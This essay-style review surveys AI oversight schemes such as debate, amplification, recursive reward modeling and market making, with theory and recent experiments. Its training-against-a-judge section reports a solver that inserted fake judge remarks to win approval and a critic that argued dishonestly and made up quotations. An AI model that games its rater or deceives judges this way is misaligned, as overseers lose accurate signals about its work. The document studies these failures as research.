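In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able, properly motivated models, one of them truthful, and they examine whether a single prover can replace them. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that no single-prover method works for every computation with every oracle, because the result may depend on every one of the oracle's answers, and the checker would then have to check them all. Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough in two special cases. In the first, the oracle has a simple algebraic structure, and the checker needs only one query. In the second, the computation is robust, meaning that its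 result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change, so the checker can test a sample of them. In the most efficient version, which is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time, the sample size is proportional to 1/ε, however many answers the computation uses.

They think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgment, since people make mistakes anyway, and suggest asking several people and taking the majority. This helps less when one bad part makes the whole bad, as in their example of a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. With 2,000 passages and eleven people judging each, there are 22,000 answers, but changing six of them can flip the verdict on one passage and so on the contract. That makes ε about 1 in 4,400, and the sample would have to be larger than the 2,000 judgments needed to check each passage once. Spot checks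 are better suited to questions that depend on many small considerations.

### Can anybody build an optimal model?

A reader of Hubinger's first post argued that results about the optimum undermine the case for the schemes. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At their optimum, all four schemes would solve problems outside P.
3. The arguments for the safety of these schemes are about their optimal models.

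The first two claims imply that nobody can build an optimal model, and all three imply that the existing arguments wouldn't show that the models people do build are safe. On this view, it is bad news when a scheme can access a large complexity class, because its optimum is then further from any model people actually build.

Hubinger agreed that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily carry over to real models. He thought this meant people also need guarantees that hold away from the optimum, but he didn't count it against a scheme. He described the proofs as something like analogies that help show how powerful the proposals are in theory. Irving and colleagues had said the same of their own proof, adding that they didn't expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE.

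Another reader objected to the first premise as stated, because ordinary laptops routinely run algorithms for problems outside P, although those algorithms take too long on large inputs. The first reader answered that "can" meant "can in practice".

Shah replied that P represents what H can do in these proofs, so the first premise means "nobody can build a machine that solves problems H can't solve", which is much less plausible. Taken literally, the claim that people can solve everything in P and machines nothing more would mean that no machine could ever outperform a person. Shah also thought it was false that people can solve everything in P. He can solve a small enough instance of a hard logic problem, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, so a problem in P can still take more time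 than a person has.

Shah thinks the proofs show how a scheme is meant to outperform a human. He compared them to proofs that a learning algorithm would converge under ideal conditions. He would have more faith in an algorithm that started from such a proof, even if engineers later changed it and the conditions never held. By this standard he found the debate proof more convincing than the others. Its two sides narrow their disagreement until H can settle it, which is also how people expect real debates to reward honesty. The proofs for the other schemes simulate Turing machines, which nobody expects a useful tree of people to do.

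The objection succeeds against the argument that a trained system is safe because its optimum is safe, but it has less force for moderately hard questions. For example, summing eight numbers breaks down only into summing shorter lists. A real model can learn the right answers to all of these sums, so it can match the fixed point exactly on them. Many valuable tasks may also lie within P. One commenter gives the example of estimating how efficient a new wind turbine would be, where the obstacle may be that nobody has yet written the right program. An AI system that wrote it would achieve something people hadn't, without solving any problem outside P.

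### A larger class is not a better aim

High complexity classes are attractive because they suggest that a safe scheme need not be weak. Irving and colleagues hoped debate could achieve alignment "without sacrificing model strength", since in theory only the models' capacity would limit it. But the definition covers only whether M correctly answers yes-or-no questions under a suitable strategy for H, not what M is trying to do. Questions such as whether a drug trial is ethical don't belong to any of these classes unless somebody first specifies what makes an answer correct.

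A scheme's complexity class is weak evidence about its alignment, as imitative and approval-based amplification show. Both access EXP, but only because the proof assumes that H rates answers by how close they are to H's own. If H instead rates answers by how good they look, approval-based amplification can converge to a wrong total even for the eight numbers. For both schemes, H has a strategy that reaches EXP, but a real H may not follow it.

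The power of the tree is also hard to combine with the argument for trusting it. In the proofs for EXP and R, each person applies a machine's rule without knowing what the machine is for. Hubinger's instructions for HCH forbid this, so the proofs don't apply to a tree that follows those instructions. What such a tree could solve depends on how well people can break down problems they understand.

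## How close real training comes to the limits

If nobody can build an optimal model for the hardest problems, the limits matter only to the extent that real training moves toward them. Each limit assumes a model that is large enough to represent the target and right on every input, including inputs not seen in training. Debate and market making also assume that two models reach an equilibrium.

| Scheme | What must hold on every input | What the model must be able to represent | What training must find |
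|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | M gives the same answer as Amp(M), for every question and subquestion | What the whole tree of people would answer | The right fixed point, if there are several |
| Debate | Each debater makes its best available reply | Winning play against any opponent | An equilibrium, which may require strategies that neither debater has tried |
| Recursive reward modeling | The reward model predicts H's rating of every possible answer | H's ratings and the top-rated answer | The top-rated answer at every level, starting from the lowest |
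| Market making | M predicts H's final belief | H's reaction to any set of arguments | Play in which no argument moves M's prediction, if such play exists |

### What a perfect score leaves open

There are 100 million lists of eight digits. Suppose M trains to add the digits in a million of them and gets every total right. A model that stored those million totals and answered 0 to everything else would also have zero training loss. A total can be anything from 0 to 72, so there are 73^99,000,000 ways to answer the lists that M never saw. All of them are compatible with zero training loss, but only one gives the correct total for every list. Which one M learns depends on the network and the training method.

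Hubinger's idealization avoids this problem by definition, because his optimal model also has the lowest possible loss on everything it meets after training. A real model has to generalize, and how well it does can depend on what gives the rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on half of a set of math problems and tested it on the other half. When a program checked the answers, the model earned much more reward on the training problems than on the new ones. The gap was much smaller when another language model judged the answers, and the researchers don't know why.

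A model could also ask for help when its data don't settle the answer. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about a paper on imitation, describes a learner that keeps many hypotheses about the person it copies and asks that person when plausible hypotheses disagree. If an event would be unlikely with the person in charge, the proof limits how likely it can be with the learner in charge. The learner asks less often over time. The proof assumes that the correct hypothesis is among the learner's hypotheses from the start.

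Christiano replied that the learner might still need to ask far too often. Suppose it considers N hypotheses, only one of them correct, and faces N decisions. On one decision, the same disastrous action looks best under every wrong hypothesis. On each of the others, the right action looks disastrous under a single wrong hypothesis. The learner can't tell which decision is dangerous, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows as the prior weight on the correct hypothesis shrinks, and Christiano thought this weight was probably less than 2^(−10^14).

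Another commenter proposed a rule for yes-or-no predictions that needs fewer questions. For example, suppose malign hypotheses weigh at most 0.1 in total. If hypotheses weighing 0.6 predict "yes" and hypotheses weighing 0.3 predict "no", the learner can safely answer "yes", since removing every malign hypothesis wouldn't change which side leads. If the weights are 0.45 and 0.40, it asks the person, and the reply rules out about half of the remaining weight. In general, if malign hypotheses weigh at most ε in total and the correct one weighs at least δ, the learner asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. Christiano agreed that this solves the problem for a person who always answers a given question the same way. But he gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more, which would make the rule useless.

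### How errors add up

Even a model that generalizes well will make some mistakes, and the schemes differ in how much a mistake affects the answer. Suppose again that each step fails independently 1 percent of the time, and that one failure makes the answer wrong. A tree of n steps is then right with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is about 93 percent for the seven additions, but about 0.003 percent for the 1,023 additions needed to sum a list of 1,024 numbers.

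Debate does much better on this measure. It follows a single path, halving the 1,024 numbers ten times, so H checks about ten steps. H gets all of them right about 90 percent of the time, provided that the debaters find the right path.

To be right 99 percent of the time, the tree of 1,023 steps would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step. Christiano raised the same issue about the learner that asks for help. In a tree of N people, the extra risk from replacing each person with a copy may have to be as low as 1/N, and he expected the number of questions the learner asks the real person to grow at least in proportion to N.

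This simple model understates the tree's accuracy because people can repeat steps. If five people do each addition and the majority wins, a step fails about once in 100,000 times, and the tree of 1,023 steps is right about 99 percent of the time. This takes only five times as much work. A wrong step also doesn't always make the answer wrong. A doctor who misreads one of twenty signs may still make the right diagnosis.

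But the model also assumes that errors are independent, and a vote can't correct a mistake that every copy of H shares. Shared mistakes are even worse for debate, because the liar can choose which half of the list to put the error in at every split. Suppose H always gets about ten of the 1,023 additions wrong, and at least one of those mistakes favors the liar. A liar who knows which one can steer the debate to that addition and win every time. The 90 percent figure therefore doesn't hold for a judge with fixed mistakes that an opponent has learned.

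Errors can also build up across generations of models, as in recursive reward modeling, where each agent helps to train the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies this kind of chain using games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. A system that passes oversight becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The paper measures capability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games out of eleven. When the overseen system had that advantage, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the hidden-role game Mafia, 10.0 percent for finding backdoors in code and 9.4 percent for a war game. All four rates fell further for stronger systems.

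### What counts as a close copy of HCH

Nobody can train a perfect copy of HCH, so imitative amplification needs an approximate copy to be good enough. According to Wei Dai's account of an email exchange with Christiano, Hubinger and William Saunders, Christiano thought this was a big problem. Once the amplified human can do more than the model being trained could ever represent, getting as close as possible to HCH doesn't lead to good results unless "close" is defined in a rather sophisticated way.

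For example, suppose M is too small to add a list of 1,024 digits. The totals of such lists are nearly always between 4,300 and 4,900, so M can reduce its loss by learning to guess a number in that range. "I can't add this many numbers" would be more useful but would score worse, because the tree never gives that reply. Similarly, if the tree writes a long program, M may copy most of it and produce something that doesn't run, when it could have written a shorter program that did.

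Dai suggested that the amplified human could learn to give simpler answers, as a teacher does with a child. The overseer would gradually raise the difficulty, going back to try another approach whenever M stopped learning. He got no reply on this point. This method would keep the target within M's reach, but someone would have to check that the simplified answers were still good.

Training on ratings also avoids the problem, because H can give a high rating to a short program that looks nothing like H's own. This helps explain why Christiano and Ought moved toward approval-based amplification. Saunders also thought the approval-based version was easier to test with people, though he still leaned toward imitation where possible. The drawback of ratings is that the model can again search for answers that fool the rater.

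Yudkowsky's objection, in the critique that MIRI published, is about safety. He granted that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be exactly as trustworthy, but asked how quickly that guarantee disappears as the copy gets worse. He thought the guarantee would mostly survive if the copy were the same person with slightly lower intelligence, but he expected a clever adversary to break it quickly if the copy were merely close by some numerical measure of its outputs.

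Even if people can't tell a copy apart from a human, it may still do harmful things that they can't detect. Yudkowsky's example was a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also makes the computer's memory send out phone signals. Anyone can check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else.

He also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that plays exactly like one historical master than to build one that beats him. A model that could copy a person perfectly might therefore already have to be a dangerous superintelligence, and developers would need it before they could use the scheme meant to make such systems safe.

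Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible but said his approach doesn't depend on it. He hoped that a stronger, amplified overseer with access to the model's internal reasoning could detect harmful side effects, and that developers could search for inputs on which the model would behave badly. He considered both problems hard and wrote that if either proved impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. This answers Yudkowsky, but it makes the trained model's safety depend on the oversight as well as on whether the tree itself is good.

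In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Hubinger agreed that a model that only behaves like the person is not safe to amplify. He wants a model that is actually trying to imitate the person and whose goal concerns only its own outputs, so that it has no reason to gather computing power to imitate better. Whether training can produce such a model is again the inner alignment problem.

### Amplification with a program in place of H

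The 2018 amplification experiments are the most direct test of whether training can approach the fixed point. Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five kinds of puzzle, all with answers a program could check. In one, the model was given a rule for rearranging 64 items and had to predict where an item would end up after as many as 64 repetitions. Others included finding the shortest route between two points in a network and the root of a tree. These puzzles break down naturally into smaller ones. For example, applying a rule 64 times is the same as applying it 32 times and then another 32.

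A second model learned to predict how the program standing in for H would split the questions. It had to keep learning throughout, because the replies it received changed as the main model improved. Amplification solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model that learned directly from correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. Amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of examples.

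More training moved the answers toward the limit, which the researchers could check because the limit was the correct answer. But the puzzles made every assumption in the table easy to satisfy. Subquestions were always smaller than the original questions, the researchers chose training questions that covered the subquestions, and the target was within the model's ability. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from a moving target without becoming unstable.

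### When the judge can't see the text

Early work on debate between language models gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, typically about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) long. Two debaters who could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could show quotes that a program had checked against the text. For comparison, a single "consultant" argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

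| Judge | No help | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model acting as a judge preferred. As the arguments became more persuasive, judges became more accurate with two debaters but less accurate with one consultant. Debaters also won more often when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill.

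That is what the honest-equilibrium claim predicts, but the setting makes the claim easier to satisfy. A dishonest debater couldn't forge a checked quote, so the judge had a few facts it could be certain of. The judge also lacked only the text and was otherwise about as capable as the debaters, unlike a person judging a system that reasons better than they do.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate copies of itself on the same kind of question, which changes the model rather than only selecting among its arguments. Earlier language-model judges had believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it was, so they first trained a better-calibrated judge. Even with this judge, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the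 only method in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters became stronger.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study that Kenton also led, let the judge see the same information as the debaters in mathematics, coding and logic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the benefit of debate in such settings as weak or absent, and investigate when it helps.

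### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They scored each judge by averaging its accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones.

Adding a critic improved this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no real difference for the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points. The improvement required a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and a judge that checked the critic's claims. For the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked the solutions much less after seeing the critic's response.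 Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. It matters for recursive reward modeling as well as debate, since a critic assists the human rater. But nobody trained any of these models on the resulting ratings, so the experiment tests one step toward the limit and doesn't show what happens when a model optimizes against them.

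### Training against a judge

Kenton and colleagues tested that step directly by training a model to solve math problems for a weaker judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and didn't change during training. In the first version, the reward was the share of eight verdicts that accepted the model's answer, which resembles approval training with an unaided rater. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, who argued that the solution was wrong and received one minus the solver's reward. A third version rewarded only correct answers, which shows roughly how well training can do with perfect supervision.

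Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert remarks written as if they came from the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. More optimization moved the solver away from correct answers and toward whatever the judge would accept, which is the expected limit when H rates by appearance.

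The version with a critic reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 percent on new problems, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent with perfect supervision. It also stayed near its peak, which may matter more than the two extra points, because developers without correct answers to compare against can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also looked for signs of an equilibrium by pitting solvers and critics from nearby stages of training against one another. Both sides improved at first. After about 40 percent of training, neither consistently beat the other's slightly earlier or later versions, and there was no clear sign of cycling. Accuracy stopped improving at about the same time, short of the level with perfect supervision. Training had apparently settled, but improvements that neither side was finding may still have existed.

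Training produced a dishonest critic. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it received no reward for agreeing. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also complained about harmless ambiguities in the question. The solver still learned to answer correctly more often, and its answer is the one a user would take. This suggests that a debater can become more accurate even when its opponent argues in bad faith, which is weaker than the claim that honesty is the equilibrium.

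Two further results bear on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to judge solutions accurately when trained to do so, but it learned only slowly when rewarded for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict. When critiques had no length limit, the critic soon won almost every debate because the judge favored long replies. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training would probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

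With an even weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to write fewer than fifty words, the critic made up quotations and bluffed. Letting the solver reply brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, although its replies became more aggressive. This supports the idea that extra turns can make up for a weak judge, at least over the range tested.

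In similar 2026 training runs by Wells and colleagues, judge hacking got worse even as the solver improved. Kenton and colleagues suspect the task partly explains the difference, because the model in those runs could already solve most of the problems before training.

### Does optimizing the critic matter?

The theory of debate describes two debaters who both play as well as possible. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether the second debater's skill matters, using a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, a model wrote fifty solutions, fifty critiques of each solution and twenty rebuttals of each critique, which cost about $500 per question. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver or the critic chose the best of n attempts.

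If an answer ranks r-th from the bottom among N answers, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

One draw from fifty equally likely answers gives the top answer 2 percent of the time. Ten independent draws include it about 18 percent of the time, and at the limit it would always come up.

On programming problems, optimizing the solver against the judge alone made it win more often and answer less accurately. Adding a critic removed this effect. But also optimizing the critic made no clear difference on any of the three kinds of task, and adding a rebuttal made answers worse on formal mathematical proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the researchers say that stronger optimization of the solver might reveal a benefit. So far, the gains have come from adding a critic rather than from optimizing it, so they are weak evidence about the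 equilibrium, where the critic would have to find whatever flaw the solver had learned to hide.

### Human judges

All of these judges except some of Khan and colleagues' were language models, but the limits are defined by a human H. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. In each debate, one copy of a language model argued for a true statement and another copy for a false one, about one of ten little-known scientific or technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Each copy wrote three arguments of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

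People chose the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before reading the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. With a single consultant, their accuracy barely changed, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Groups with weighted votes did best, going from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. When people answered a question on a related subject after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

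Language model judges improved less reliably. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. In groups of similar models, a lone correct judge gave up its answer more often than a lone incorrect judge adopted the right one. Discussion can therefore spread a mistake, and adding judges helps little if they share it.

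The human result is encouraging, but an honest equilibrium requires the judge to prefer honesty more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. In the experiment, people chose the truth slightly more than half the time, on average, against a model that nobody had trained to deceive them. That is compatible with the requirement but far from proof that it holds. The debaters also didn't improve during the experiment, so it can't show whether more optimization would push human judges toward the truth or away from it.

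### Prices without a person

For market making, the closest experiment is *From Competition to Coordination*, from November 2025. One copy of a language model gives a probability that a claim is true, and another copy plays the adversary. They stop after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three are within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compare the first and final answers on questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

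The procedure improved the Qwen models' accuracy by about 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the kind of question. The GPT models gained 1 to 3 points on most kinds of question but lost a point on questions about justice. Medium-sized models gained the most. The researchers suggest that the smallest models couldn't make good use of the arguments and that the largest had less room to improve.

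These prices are the model's own confidence, which the researchers compare with an answer key. They don't estimate a human's settled belief, because no human reads the arguments and nobody trains the models. Some of the answer keys contain people's opinions, such as verdicts on dilemmas posted in an online forum, but those people hadn't heard the arguments, so their opinions aren't settled in Hubinger's sense either.

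The stopping rule can be met before the model's own view has settled. Predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 would count as an equilibrium, although the first means that the claim is probably false and the others that it is probably true. Even after three similar predictions, another argument might still change the result, since the second model may have failed to find it. The researchers assume that both models participate in good faith and don't test deceptive arguments.

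The results show that a model can sometimes correct itself after reading a counterargument, which market making would need. To test market making's limit, researchers would have to record what people believe after reading every argument, train M to predict that belief, and check whether M's first prediction gets closer to it as training continues. They would also have to train the adversary, because the difficulties with the coins arise only when the adversary learns to exploit M's predictions.
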